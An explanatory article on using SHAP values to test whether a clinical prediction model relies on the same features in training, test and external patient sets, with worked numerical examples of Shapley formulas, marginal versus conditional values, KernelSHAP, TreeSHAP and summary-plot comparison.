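# Using SHAP values to check whether a clinical classifier relies on consistent features across training and test data

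## The classifier, the data splits and the question being asked

A clinical classifier is a model that estimates the probability of an outcome, such as death during the admission or survival for two years, from a patient's hospital records. Many of these models use tabular data, with one row per patient and one column for each feature, such as age, sex, serum creatinine or a history of diabetes. Another column holds the outcome. Researchers fit the model to patients whose outcomes they know, then use it to predict unknown outcomes for other patients.

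SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) values divide the difference between a patient's prediction and a baseline among the features, so a doctor can see how much creatinine raised the predicted risk and how much age lowered it. Clinical researchers often plot these values separately for the patients used to fit the model and for held-out patients, and treat similar plots as a sign that the model relies on the same features in both groups. How well this comparison supports that conclusion depends on how the researchers divided their patients and what they mean by "the same features".

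In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026) built classifiers for people with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer who were starting immunotherapy. The main version uses nine routinely collected features: sex, smoking status, performance status (a doctor's grading of how well the patient manages daily life, where 0 means fully active), the level of the tumour protein PD-L1, spread of the cancer to bone, to liver and to brain, and two blood results. One outcome they predict is survival for at least 24 months. The researchers also made SHAP summary plots, which show one dot per patient for each feature, for both the training patients and the held-out patients.

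### Training, test and external sets

The researchers enrolled 2,396 patients at six hospitals and used 2,075 of them for the main model. They first set aside the 251 of these patients who came from the University of Chicago. They then divided the other 1,824, from hospitals in Italy, Germany, Greece, Spain and Israel, into 1,550 for fitting the model and 274 for checking it.

The 1,550 patients are the training set, the only ones who influence the fitted model. The 274 are the test set, patients from the same source whom the researchers kept out of fitting. The Chicago patients are an external set, meaning patients from another hospital or another period. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes internal from external validation by purpose. Internal validation checks a model on its own patient population to assess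 reproducibility and overfitting, while external validation checks it on patients from elsewhere or from a later period to assess whether it also works for them.

Before using the test set, modellers also have to make choices such as which algorithm to use and how complex the model should be. They can compare the options by cross-validation within the training set. They split the training patients into groups called folds, usually of equal size, fit the model on all but one, score it on the one left out, and repeat until each fold has been left out once. Prelaj and colleagues made each of the five hospitals a fold, so each round trained the model on patients from four hospitals and tested it on patients from the fifth. This is a harder test than random folds would give.

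The usual performance measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many medical papers call the c-statistic. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is expected from random guessing, and 1 means perfect ranking. For two-year survival, Prelaj and colleagues report an AUC of 0.74 in the test set and 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.68) in the external set.

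Drops of this kind are common. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues describe one in *All models are local* (2023). Epic, a large American vendor of electronic health records, reported AUCs of 0.73 to 0.83 for its sepsis model at three health systems, but later studies elsewhere found AUCs of 0.60 to 0.64. Youssef and colleagues conclude that an external set supports claims about one population, in one facility, over one period, and that hospitals should test a model locally and keep testing it.

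### What can go wrong between one set and another

Overfitting means learning chance patterns in the training set that do not hold in new patients. If the six training patients with a platelet count between 212 and 215 all happened to die, a flexible enough model will link that narrow range to death.

In *Machine learning models for mortality prediction in patients with spontaneous subarachnoid hemorrhage*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2025) predicted death in hospital after a type of brain bleed from 12 features, including age, creatinine and blood glucose. They used 897 patients for training and 224 for testing. LightGBM, an algorithm that adds up many small decision trees, scored an AUC of 0.99 on the training set and 0.84 on the test set, while logistic regression scored 0.85 and 0.86. The test set contained only 46 deaths, too few to rank the two models confidently, so LightGBM had probably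 found much the same signal as the regression but also fitted noise in the training data. The gap between its two scores shows that the noise is there, but not which of the 12 features carried it.

Covariate shift is a difference in the distribution of the features, P(X), between two sets of patients. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* gives the example of a model developed in adults and then tried on children. The lung cancer study has a lot of covariate shift. Fully active patients made up 30% of the training set and 33% of the test set, but only 2% of the external set. Women made up 35% of the training set and 59% of the external set.

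Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome Y given the features X. For example, a patient admitted with Covid-19 and a given set of symptoms and scan findings faced a different risk after vaccination than before it. Older definitions of covariate shift required P(Y|X) to stay the same, which kept it separate from concept shift. *A Unified Framework* drops that requirement because the two shifts tend to occur together in practice, and its definitions are more useful for clinical data. Its example comes from sleep medicine. Researchers picked people from the general population who matched a sleep clinic's patients on every measured characteristic, but prediction still did not work equally well in both groups because nobody had measured all the reasons people are referred to a sleep clinic.

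A fall in AUC alone is not enough to distinguish the two kinds of shift. When patients are more alike, their predicted risks are closer together and the AUC drops, even if the relation between each feature and the outcome is unchanged. Van Calster and colleagues cite a validation of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in external data. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised it to 0.68, which accounts for about a third of the loss. Prelaj and colleagues attribute their drop in Chicago to population differences. That is plausible given the figures above, but the two AUCs don't rule out a contribution from concept shift.

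Leakage has two forms. In one, the features contain information that would not be available when the prediction is needed, as when a model predicts death in hospital from a billing code for brain death. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately built three such models to predict death in hospital, using only diagnostic codes from 180,640 patients at a Boston hospital. American hospitals finalise these codes only after discharge. The researchers split the patients by date of admission and removed from the test set anyone who also had an admission in the training set. All three models still reached a test AUC of about 0.97, because the test rows contained the same kind of leaked information as the training rows. Of 92 published models that used this hospital's data to predict an outcome of the current admission, 37 relied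 on such codes.

In the other form, information passes from the test set to the training set. This usually happens when researchers choose features using every patient's outcome and only then set the test patients aside. *Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth* reassesses a published gene-expression model and suggests that this may have happened there. The researchers report making the same mistake in an earlier submission of their own, which a reviewer caught. In a brain tumour study, *Nested Cross-Validation Reveals Performance Inflation in MRI Radiomics for Early Mortality Prediction*, selecting image features on the full dataset before cross-validation raised the AUC by as much as 0.223. Models in that study that used only clinical features were unaffected because they involved no data-driven selection. The nine lung cancer features are also fairly safe from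 this kind of leakage, because senior oncologists chose them on clinical grounds.

A review of kidney disease models, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, describes two more forms of data leakage that are easy to miss in a table of laboratory results. Some studies predict kidney disease from the blood values that define it, and others let repeated records from one person appear in both the training and test data.

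### Why equal accuracy does not settle which features matter

Even if a model avoids all of these problems and has the same AUC in two sets of patients, it may rely on different features in each, because AUC is calculated only from predictions and outcomes.

A classifier can have the same AUC on two datasets while relying on different features. In a made-up example, a fitted model gives one point for age over 70 and one for raised creatinine. Ward A has 100 patients, all with normal creatinine. Half are over 70, and 20 of them die, compared with 5 of the younger patients. Ward B has 100 patients, all under 70. Half have raised creatinine, and 20 of them die, compared with 5 of the rest. The AUC is 0.70 on both wards, but the model ranks patients only by age on ward A and only by creatinine on ward B.

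Two different models can also reach the same accuracy in different ways, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) gives a hospital example. The researchers trained 15 neural networks to predict acute kidney injury from health records of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, using three network designs and five random seeds for each (the seed fixes the random starting point of training). On ordinary test data, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a precision-recall measure. The researchers then altered the test data by shifting the recorded time of day and deleting blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Scores fell and varied more, and of two networks that differed only in their seed, one reacted far more strongly than the other. Some of the networks therefore relied heavily on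 when staff took blood and which tests they ordered, which could not be seen from the standard test score. A network trained without any timestamp did just as well on the ordinary test data.

Statistical testing doesn't help to choose among such models either. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 medical imaging models in groups of 50. Models within a group differed only in their random starting weights, and statistical tests could distinguish just two of the 1,000 from the best in their group. Yet models within a group disagreed on between 1.2% and half of the images, depending on the group. Similarly, *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) reviews results from Bontonou and colleagues (2025), who found that different types of gene-expression classifier reach similar accuracy from substantially different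 top-ranked genes.

Sometimes a classifier relies on hidden features that no clinician would accept. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78 in a randomly chosen test set. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases matched for age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on the scanner and on how urgently the doctor had ordered the image, it fell to 0.52, close to guessing. The random split had put the same scanners and ordering habits into both the training and test sets, so the model could score well even if it recognised very little about bones.

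This is why researchers turn to feature attributions, of which SHAP values are the most familiar kind in clinical work. An attribution is at least relevant to the question because, unlike the AUC, it gives some information about features.

### Three meanings of "consistent features"

Papers that report consistent SHAP results are often answering different questions under the same name.

The paired plots for training and test patients address whether one fitted model gives features similar weight in both groups. The model stays the same and only the patients change. The comparison doesn't need the patients' outcomes, because computing SHAP values requires only the model and the feature values.

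Refitting a model on different patients shows whether it still relies on the same features. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery*, studied 88 patients recovering from hip fracture surgery. They repeated five-fold cross-validation ten times, which gave 50 fitted versions of each model. Each time, they computed SHAP values only for the held-out patients, and they recorded each feature's average rank and how often it ranked in the top five. A related check keeps the same patients and changes the algorithm. *Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing, generalized anxiety disorder* compares SHAP rankings across three types of tree model whose AUCs were hard to tell apart. The SHAP calculation can also add randomness when the model is fixed, and Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation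 Multiplicity in SHAP*, measure this separately from the effect of retraining.

Testing whether the features the model uses predict the outcome in new patients requires those patients' outcomes. Most readers probably have this question in mind when they see two matching SHAP plots, but the plots do not include outcomes.

Published work does little to distinguish these checks. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* reports a "SHAP consistency verification" on 100 random resamples of a training set of 165 children, and counts a feature as stable if, among other things, it ranks in the top ten in at least 90 of the resamples. This compares SHAP rankings from one model across slightly different groups of children if the model stays fixed, or from different fits of the model if it is refitted to each resample. Neither version tests whether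 the features predict anything in children outside the training set.

A good answer to one of the three questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. In the hip fracture study, the same features kept recurring across the 50 splits, but the models' AUCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.67.

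## How a SHAP value is computed

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players who contributed different amounts. Lundberg and Lee built SHAP on this rule in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between one patient's prediction and a baseline.

### The Shapley formula

The rule needs a number v(S) for every set S of features. This is the model's average prediction when the patient's values are known for the features in S and unknown for the rest. To fill in unknown features, the calculation borrows values from the background data, a group of reference patients. When no features are known, v is the average prediction over the background data, which is the baseline. When all of them are known, v is the patient's own prediction. The SHAP value of feature i is

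φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of the M! possible feature orders in which the features in S come first and i comes next. The second bracket is the change in the average prediction when the value of i becomes known after the values in S. The SHAP value of i is therefore the average change in the prediction when i is revealed, taken over every order in which the patient's features can be revealed one at a time.

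A made-up model predicts the risk of death in hospital from two yes-or-no features: whether the patient is old, and whether creatinine is high, which is a sign of poor kidney function. The predicted risk is 0.10 for a patient with neither, 0.20 with old age alone, 0.30 with high creatinine alone, and 0.80 with both. The four types of patient are equally common in the background data, so the baseline is 0.35.

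The model predicts 0.80 for an old patient with high creatinine. If only the age is known, creatinine is equally likely to be low or high, so the average prediction is (0.20 + 0.80)/2 = 0.50. If only the creatinine is known, the average prediction is (0.30 + 0.80)/2 = 0.55. When age is added first, it raises the prediction from 0.35 to 0.50, and creatinine then raises it to 0.80. When creatinine is added first, it raises the prediction from 0.35 to 0.55, and age then raises it to 0.80. Each feature's SHAP value is the average of its two increases, which is (0.15 + 0.25)/2 = 0.20 for age and (0.30 + 0.20)/2 = 0.25 for creatinine.

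The order matters because the two features interact. Old age adds more risk when creatinine is high. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard et al., 2024) describes a SHAP value as the feature's own effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. Here age contributes 0.15 by itself and creatinine 0.20. The remaining 0.10 of the 0.45 total rise comes from their interaction and is split equally, so the SHAP values are 0.20 for age and 0.25 for creatinine. A single SHAP value doesn't show how much of it came from an interaction, but comparing patients can. For an old patient with low creatinine, the SHAP value for age is only 0.10, half of what it is for the first patient.

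### What the formula guarantees

A patient's SHAP values always add up to the prediction minus the baseline. In the example, 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.80 − 0.35. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. Because every SHAP value is in the units of the model's output, the values for age and creatinine can share one axis on a plot, even though age is measured in years and creatinine in micromoles per litre. Local accuracy also holds for a badly overfitted model, so it doesn't show that a model is good.

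The sum also provides an easy way to test the software. Alibi's *Explaining Tree Models with Interventional Feature Perturbation Tree SHAP*, a worked example from an open-source explanation library, applied this test to 2,560 people in a census dataset. The totals were off by a constant 0.5 for 2,557 of them, which the example attributes to how the software added the model's starting value. The error was different for the other three, and the example does not explain it.

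*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) lists three more properties. A feature that never changes v, whatever else is known, gets a value of zero (the dummy property). Two features that always change v by the same amount get equal values (symmetry). If a model is the sum of two others, its SHAP values are the sums of theirs (linearity). Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that has these three properties and also gives values that add up correctly.

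Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a slightly different list of properties, which includes consistency. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its SHAP value cannot fall. Ando Saabas's older method for decision trees lacks this property. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, show this with two small trees. The first gives a risk score of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and about 0 to everyone else. The second adds 10 points for a cough. Saabas's method credits features only in the order in which the tree splits on them. For a patient with both symptoms, its credit for cough falls from 40 to 25, even though cough matters more in the second tree. Cough's SHAP value rises from 30 to 35.

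These guarantees hold for any choice of v, so they do not determine how to fill in an unknown feature that is correlated with a known one. Most of the disagreement about SHAP values comes from that choice.

### Marginal and conditional values

If the model and patient stay the same but the background data changes so that half of the background patients are young with low creatinine and half are old with high creatinine, the baseline becomes (0.10 + 0.80)/2 = 0.45.

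The marginal method draws values for the unknown features from the background data, independently of the known ones. If only the patient's age is known, creatinine is still low half the time, so v is 0.50 as before. If only creatinine is known, v is 0.55. The SHAP value for age is the average of 0.05 and 0.25, or 0.15, and the SHAP value for creatinine is the average of 0.30 and 0.10, or 0.20.

The conditional method draws the unknown features from background patients who match on the known ones. Every old patient in this background has high creatinine, so knowing the age alone raises v to 0.80. Knowing the creatinine alone does the same. Whichever feature comes first gets the whole rise of 0.35 and the other gets nothing, so each averages 0.175.

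| Background data | Method | Baseline | Age | Creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four types equally common | Marginal or conditional | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Half "neither", half "both" | Marginal | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Half "neither", half "both" | Conditional | 0.45 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

The methods agree in the first row because age and creatinine are independent there. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, states that the two definitions of v agree only when the features are independent, which is rare in hospital records. The table also shows that changing the background data can change a patient's SHAP values even when the model and the patient stay the same.

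For a linear model, the marginal SHAP value is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the feature's coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the background mean. If a logistic regression adds 0.05 to the log-odds of death per year of age, an 80-year-old's SHAP value for age is 0.75 against a background with a mean age of 65, and 0.50 against one with a mean age of 70.

### "True to the model" or "true to the data"

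Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional method, but to make them easier to compute, they assumed that features were independent, which produces marginal values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the marginal method is correct and the conditional definition is wrong. Filling in a feature is an intervention on the model's input, and the model's output depends only on the input values, so any relationship between age and creatinine is a property of the patients rather than the model.

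The small example supports them. A second model ignores age and predicts 0.10 for low creatinine and 0.80 for high. On the correlated background, the marginal method gives 0 for age and 0.35 for creatinine, which describes this model correctly. The conditional method gives 0.175 to each, as it did for the first model. The two results must match because both models make the same prediction for every patient in that background. Conditional values therefore can't show which of two strongly correlated features a model uses.

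Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in American survey data. They predicted death within five years for 25,535 people with a linear model based on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not include body mass index, so the marginal value of body mass index was zero, but the conditional method gave it credit and reduced the credit of the other features. This doesn't break the dummy property, because body mass index changes the conditional v. But it means a large conditional value is not evidence that the model uses the feature.

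The marginal method can depend on predictions for kinds of patients that are missing from the data. To get 0.15 and 0.20, it ran the model on old patients with low creatinine and young patients with high creatinine, neither of which appear in the correlated background. If the training data contained none either, the model was extrapolating. Suppose the model had predicted 0.60 instead of 0.20 for the old patients with low creatinine, and 0.05 instead of 0.30 for the young patients with high creatinine. Every prediction for a real patient would be the same, but the marginal values would become 0.31 for age and 0.04 for creatinine.

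Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP values depends on the purpose. Their first example is a logistic regression that predicts whether loan applicants will default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. This was nearly inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value is exactly how far the prediction moves when that feature is set to its mean. In the second example, they used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. A sparse linear model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes, because conditional values also give credit to correlated genes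 that the model dropped.

Marginal SHAP values have been called "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data". Whether a classifier relies on the same features in two groups of patients is a question about the model, so marginal values suit it better. They still carry a risk of extrapolation, which is greatest for tightly correlated features such as creatinine and urea. Causal variants, such as the one in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), also need assumptions about which features affect which.

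In practice, the software usually determines whether SHAP values are conditional. Conditional values require estimating how each feature is distributed given every combination of the others, which is hard with data from a few hundred patients. The standard SHAP library for Python offers two main algorithms for tabular classifiers, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP works with any model, because it only needs to feed in patients and read off predictions. For each explained patient, it goes through these steps:

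1. Choose a set S of features to treat as known.
2. Build one hybrid patient from each background patient, with the explained patient's values for the features in S and the background patient's values for the rest.
3. Run the model on the hybrids and average the predictions. This gives the marginal v(S).
4. Repeat for many other sets S.
5. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts v(S) from which features are in S. Its coefficients are the SHAP values.

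The weights make the regression reproduce Shapley's formula. Lundberg and Lee showed that a set S needs the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Very small and very large sets count most, because they come closest to showing a feature's effect alone or its effect once everything else is known. With nine features, a set of one has 35 times the weight of a set of four. For the empty set and the full set the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite. The algorithm handles this by forcing the regression to match the baseline and the patient's prediction exactly.

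In the first version of the example, those constraints leave only two sets to fit: age alone, which raises the prediction by 0.15, and creatinine alone, which raises it by 0.20. The two coefficients must add up to 0.45, but these increases add up to only 0.35. Both sets have the same weight, so least squares splits the remaining 0.10 equally, giving coefficients of 0.20 for age and 0.25 for creatinine.

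The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of features. The nine-feature lung cancer model of Prelaj and colleagues has 510 feature sets besides the empty and full ones. With 200 background patients, evaluating all 510 takes 102,000 predictions for each explained patient. A model with 20 features has more than a million sets, so KernelSHAP samples some of them, and the results vary a little from run to run. By default, the SHAP library evaluates 2,048 sets plus two per feature, or 2,088 for 20 features.

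Since version 0.47, the library's KernelSHAP has also, by default, selected the ten most important features for each explained patient and set the SHAP values of the others to zero. This matters more for a consistency check than the previous default, because a reader could easily mistake those zeros for evidence that the model ignores those features. With a 12-feature model like the brain bleed classifier of Hu and colleagues, each patient would have at least two features with a value of zero unless the researchers changed the setting.

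### TreeSHAP

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a patient's data until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. LightGBM and the similar algorithm XGBoost add up the numbers from many trees, so linearity lets TreeSHAP compute SHAP values for each tree separately and add them up. TreeSHAP computes these values from the structure of the trees instead of sampling sets of features, so its results don't vary from run to run. Its two modes can give different SHAP values.

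The path-dependent mode came first, in the 2018 paper. It finds v(S) for one tree by following the patient's branch at each split on a feature in S. At any other split, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each by the share of training patients who went that way. The user supplies no background data, because the method uses the counts stored in the tree instead. Some boosted models store weighted counts. Seldon's *TreeSHAP* guide explains that these weights depend on the loss function used in training, and that with the usual loss for classifiers, patients whose predicted risk was near 50% count more than those near 0 or 100%.

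Repeating this for every set S would take far too long, so Lundberg and colleagues found a way to process all the sets in one pass. As the algorithm moves down the tree, it records what proportion of the sets would reach each branch. It keeps a separate record for each size of set, because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on size. If the tree splits on the same feature twice, the algorithm undoes the first update before it makes the second. This reduces the number of steps from the order of T × L × 2ᴹ to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in any tree and D the greatest depth. Lundberg's team explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. More recent work on speed, *QuadraSHAP* (2026), uses the fact that only the features on the path to a leaf affect that leaf's contribution.

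The 2018 paper presented these results as conditional values, but Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, show that in general they match neither the conditional nor the marginal values, even with very large datasets. The results also depend on the order of the tree's splits. For example, the training data could be the correlated background again, with just enough patients of the two mixed types for the tree to have leaves for them. If the tree splits on age first, the path-dependent values for the old patient with high creatinine are about 0.30 for age and 0.05 for creatinine. If it splits on creatinine first, they are about 0.03 and 0.32, even though both trees make the same prediction for every possible patient.

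Filom and colleagues built two trees of this kind whose top-ranked feature differed for a sizeable share of the data, and Liu and colleagues prove that more data does not always remove the error. A large ensemble should reduce the problem, since different trees split on features in different orders. An even mix of the two trees above would give about 0.16 and 0.19, close to the marginal values. In Alibi's census example, the two modes also gave broadly similar patterns, although the features that seemed to interact most strongly were different. Still, two refits of a classifier could make nearly identical predictions and have different path-dependent SHAP values.

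The interventional mode computes marginal values. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, introduced it under the name Independent Tree SHAP. It compares the explained patient with one background patient at a time and then averages. In the first version of the example, the four comparisons are:

| Background patient | Predicted risk | Credit to age | Credit to creatinine |
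|---|---|---|---|
| Young, low creatinine | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Old, low creatinine | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Young, high creatinine | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Old, high creatinine | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

A feature gets no credit when both patients have the same value for it. In each row, the two credits add up to 0.80 minus the background patient's predicted risk. The correlated background contains only the first and fourth types, and averaging those two rows gives the 0.15 and 0.20 found earlier.

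Laberge and Pequignot describe how the algorithm computes each row from a tree. It sends the explained patient and the background patient down from the top. Where both would take the same branch, it follows that branch. Where they would take different branches, it explores both and records which patient's feature value led to each. If the same feature comes up again along a path, it keeps using that patient's value. At each leaf, let a be the number of features taken from the explained patient and b the number taken from the background patient. The algorithm adds (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)! times the leaf's value to each feature taken from the explained patient, and subtracts a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)! times the leaf's value from each feature taken from the background patient.

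For the first row of the table, the leaf for old patients with high creatinine adds 0.40, half of 0.80, to each feature. The leaf for old patients with low creatinine adds 0.10 to age and subtracts 0.10 from creatinine. The leaf for young patients with high creatinine subtracts 0.15 from age and adds 0.15 to creatinine. The leaf for young patients with low creatinine subtracts 0.05 from each. The totals are 0.30 for age and 0.40 for creatinine.

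The running time grows in proportion to the number of background patients, and the library's documentation recommends using between 100 and 1,000. TreeSHAP is still much faster than KernelSHAP, which estimates the same quantity. In Alibi's comparison on 500 people from the census data, TreeSHAP took seconds and KernelSHAP took minutes. Their values differed by at most 0.15 on the log-odds scale, and they ranked the features identically.

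The SHAP library uses TreeSHAP's interventional mode if the user provides background data and the path-dependent mode otherwise. A paper that reports only "TreeSHAP" therefore doesn't specify which mode produced the values it plots. Sarpong and Commey want authors to state such assumptions alongside their results, and one sentence naming the mode is enough here.

### Log-odds or probability

The example so far has used probabilities, but boosted tree classifiers usually add up their trees' outputs on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, negative below it and positive above. By default, TreeSHAP explains the raw output of the trees. This output is in log-odds for XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers and is a probability for a random forest from scikit-learn, another common Python library. Unless the user asks for log-odds, KernelSHAP explains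 whatever number the model returns, often a probability.

On the log-odds scale, the old patient with high creatinine has a prediction of 1.39 and the baseline is −0.76. The SHAP values are 0.94 for age and 1.21 for creatinine. The baseline of −0.76 converts to a probability of 0.32, not 0.35, because averaging log-odds is different from averaging probabilities. Converting individual SHAP values the same way would be meaningless, since a value of 0 would become a probability of 0.5.

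The scale can also change which features look important. An increase of 1 in the log-odds raises a patient's risk from 1% to 2.7%, or from 50% to 73%. A feature that mainly separates very low risks from low ones can rank high on the log-odds scale and near the bottom on the probability scale. Both rankings are valid, but comparing a log-odds plot for one model with a probability plot for another makes no sense.

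TreeSHAP can produce values on the probability scale only in interventional mode. Lundberg and colleagues note that there is no simple, exact way to adjust SHAP values when a curved function transforms the model's output, so they use an approximation. For each background patient, the algorithm rescales the log-odds values so they add up to the difference in probability. In the example, this gives 0.199 for age and 0.251 for creatinine, while the exact values are 0.20 and 0.25.

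## Building and comparing the summary plots

SHAP software returns a table with one row per explained patient and one column per feature. For the made-up model that predicts death from old age and high creatinine, with the four types of patient equally common in the background data, the table looks like this:

| Patient | Predicted risk | SHAP value, age | SHAP value, creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|
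| Young, low creatinine | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Old, low creatinine | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.25 |
| Young, high creatinine | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.15 |
| Old, high creatinine | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Lundberg and colleagues introduced the summary plot in 2018 to show a whole table of this kind at once. Each feature has a row, and each patient has one dot in every row. The dot's horizontal position shows the patient's SHAP value for that feature, and its colour shows the patient's value of the feature itself, from blue for low to red for high. Dots that would overlap are stacked vertically, so a row is thicker where many patients have similar SHAP values. The plot is also called a beeswarm plot because the dots look like a swarm.

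A dot to the right of zero means the feature raised that patient's prediction, and a dot to the left means the feature lowered it. A wide row means the feature's effect varies a lot from patient to patient. If the red dots are on the right and the blue ones on the left, higher values of the feature raise the prediction. The spread within one colour comes from interactions. For example, the two old patients in the table have red dots at 0.10 and 0.20 in the age row. In a model without interactions, patients of the same age would have the same marginal SHAP value for age.

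Lundberg and colleagues' first example was a model of death over 20 years in 9,932 Americans, with 14 features. In its summary plot, the row for systolic blood pressure has a long tail of dots to the right but none to the left. High blood pressure raised the predicted risk substantially for a minority of people, and no blood pressure value lowered it by much. The researchers used an 80/20 split to choose the model's settings, but then fitted the final model to everyone and plotted everyone, so this early plot showed only people the model was trained on.

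A bar chart reduces each row to one number, the mean absolute SHAP value. In the table it is 0.15 for age and 0.20 for creatinine, although the signed values average zero for both. The SHAP library also orders the rows of the summary plot by this number. Lundberg and colleagues used the sum instead of the mean, which gives the same order within one set of patients. Only the means can be compared between sets, because a sum grows with the number of patients. The lung cancer study of Prelaj and colleagues had 1,550 training patients and 274 test patients, so a feature's sum would be more than five times as large in the training set even if its mean absolute SHAP value were the same in both.

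SHAP's *beeswarm plot* guide points out that ordering features by mean absolute SHAP value favours those with a broad average effect over those that matter rarely. Suppose one feature moves every patient's prediction by 0.10, and another moves the predictions of 5 patients in 100 by 1.6 and has no effect on the rest. The second has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.08, so it ranks lower. But a test set of 100 patients could easily contain 8 patients affected by the second feature by chance, which would raise its mean to 0.128 and reverse the order.

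### The comparison step by step

A fair comparison changes the explained patients and keeps everything else the same:

1. Save the fitted model together with its preprocessing, such as the averages that replace missing blood results. Recalculating those averages on the test patients would change the model.
2. Draw one background sample from the training set, save it, and use it for both sets.
3. Choose the algorithm, its mode and the output scale, and report all three.
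4. Compute SHAP values separately for the training patients and the test patients. In both tables, each row should add up to the prediction minus the same baseline.
5. Order the features by their mean absolute SHAP value in the training set. Use that order, the same horizontal limits and the same colour scale in both plots, and show every feature.
6. Look at the plots, then measure the differences.

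The SHAP library's default settings make step 5 harder because they order each plot by that plot's own values and show at most ten features. Two default plots can therefore show different features in different orders, but the user can fix both the order and the number of rows. *SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations)*, the guide to the Python toolkit PiML, describes different defaults. PiML explains predictions for training patients unless the user switches to test patients, and it uses probabilities for classifiers, where the SHAP library's TreeSHAP would use log-odds for an XGBoost model.

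A larger set usually contains more patients with extreme SHAP values, so the rows in its plot have longer tails even when the two sets come from the same population. Plotting a random 274 of the 1,550 lung cancer training patients beside the 274 test patients would remove this difference.

### Why both sets need the same background

Using each set's own patients as its background is an easy mistake to make, and it can hide a shift in a feature between the sets. The linear model, whose marginal SHAP value is β(x − μ), shows why. Suppose the test patients are like the training patients except that the feature is higher by δ in every one of them. Against the training background, each test patient's SHAP value is β(x + δ − μ), so the whole row moves by βδ. Against the test set's own background, the mean is also higher by δ, so the SHAP value is β(x − μ) again and the plot doesn't show the shift.

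Suppose a model has a coefficient of 0.05 per year of age, and training patients aged 55, 65 and 75 have SHAP values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Test patients aged 65, 75 and 85 should have values of 0, 0.5 and 1.0, computed against the same training background. If the test set is used as its own background, they get −0.5, 0 and 0.5 instead. The two plots then look identical if each has its own colour scale, because the 65-year-old in the test plot is as blue as the 55-year-old in the training plot. The baseline for the test set is 0.5 higher, but a summary plot does not show the baseline.

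For any model, swapping the explained patient and the background patient reverses the sign of each feature's credit. If the same set supplies both the explained patients and the background, these credits cancel, and every feature has an average marginal SHAP value of zero. Using the training and test sets as their own backgrounds therefore removes any difference between them in how far a feature pushes predictions up or down on average.

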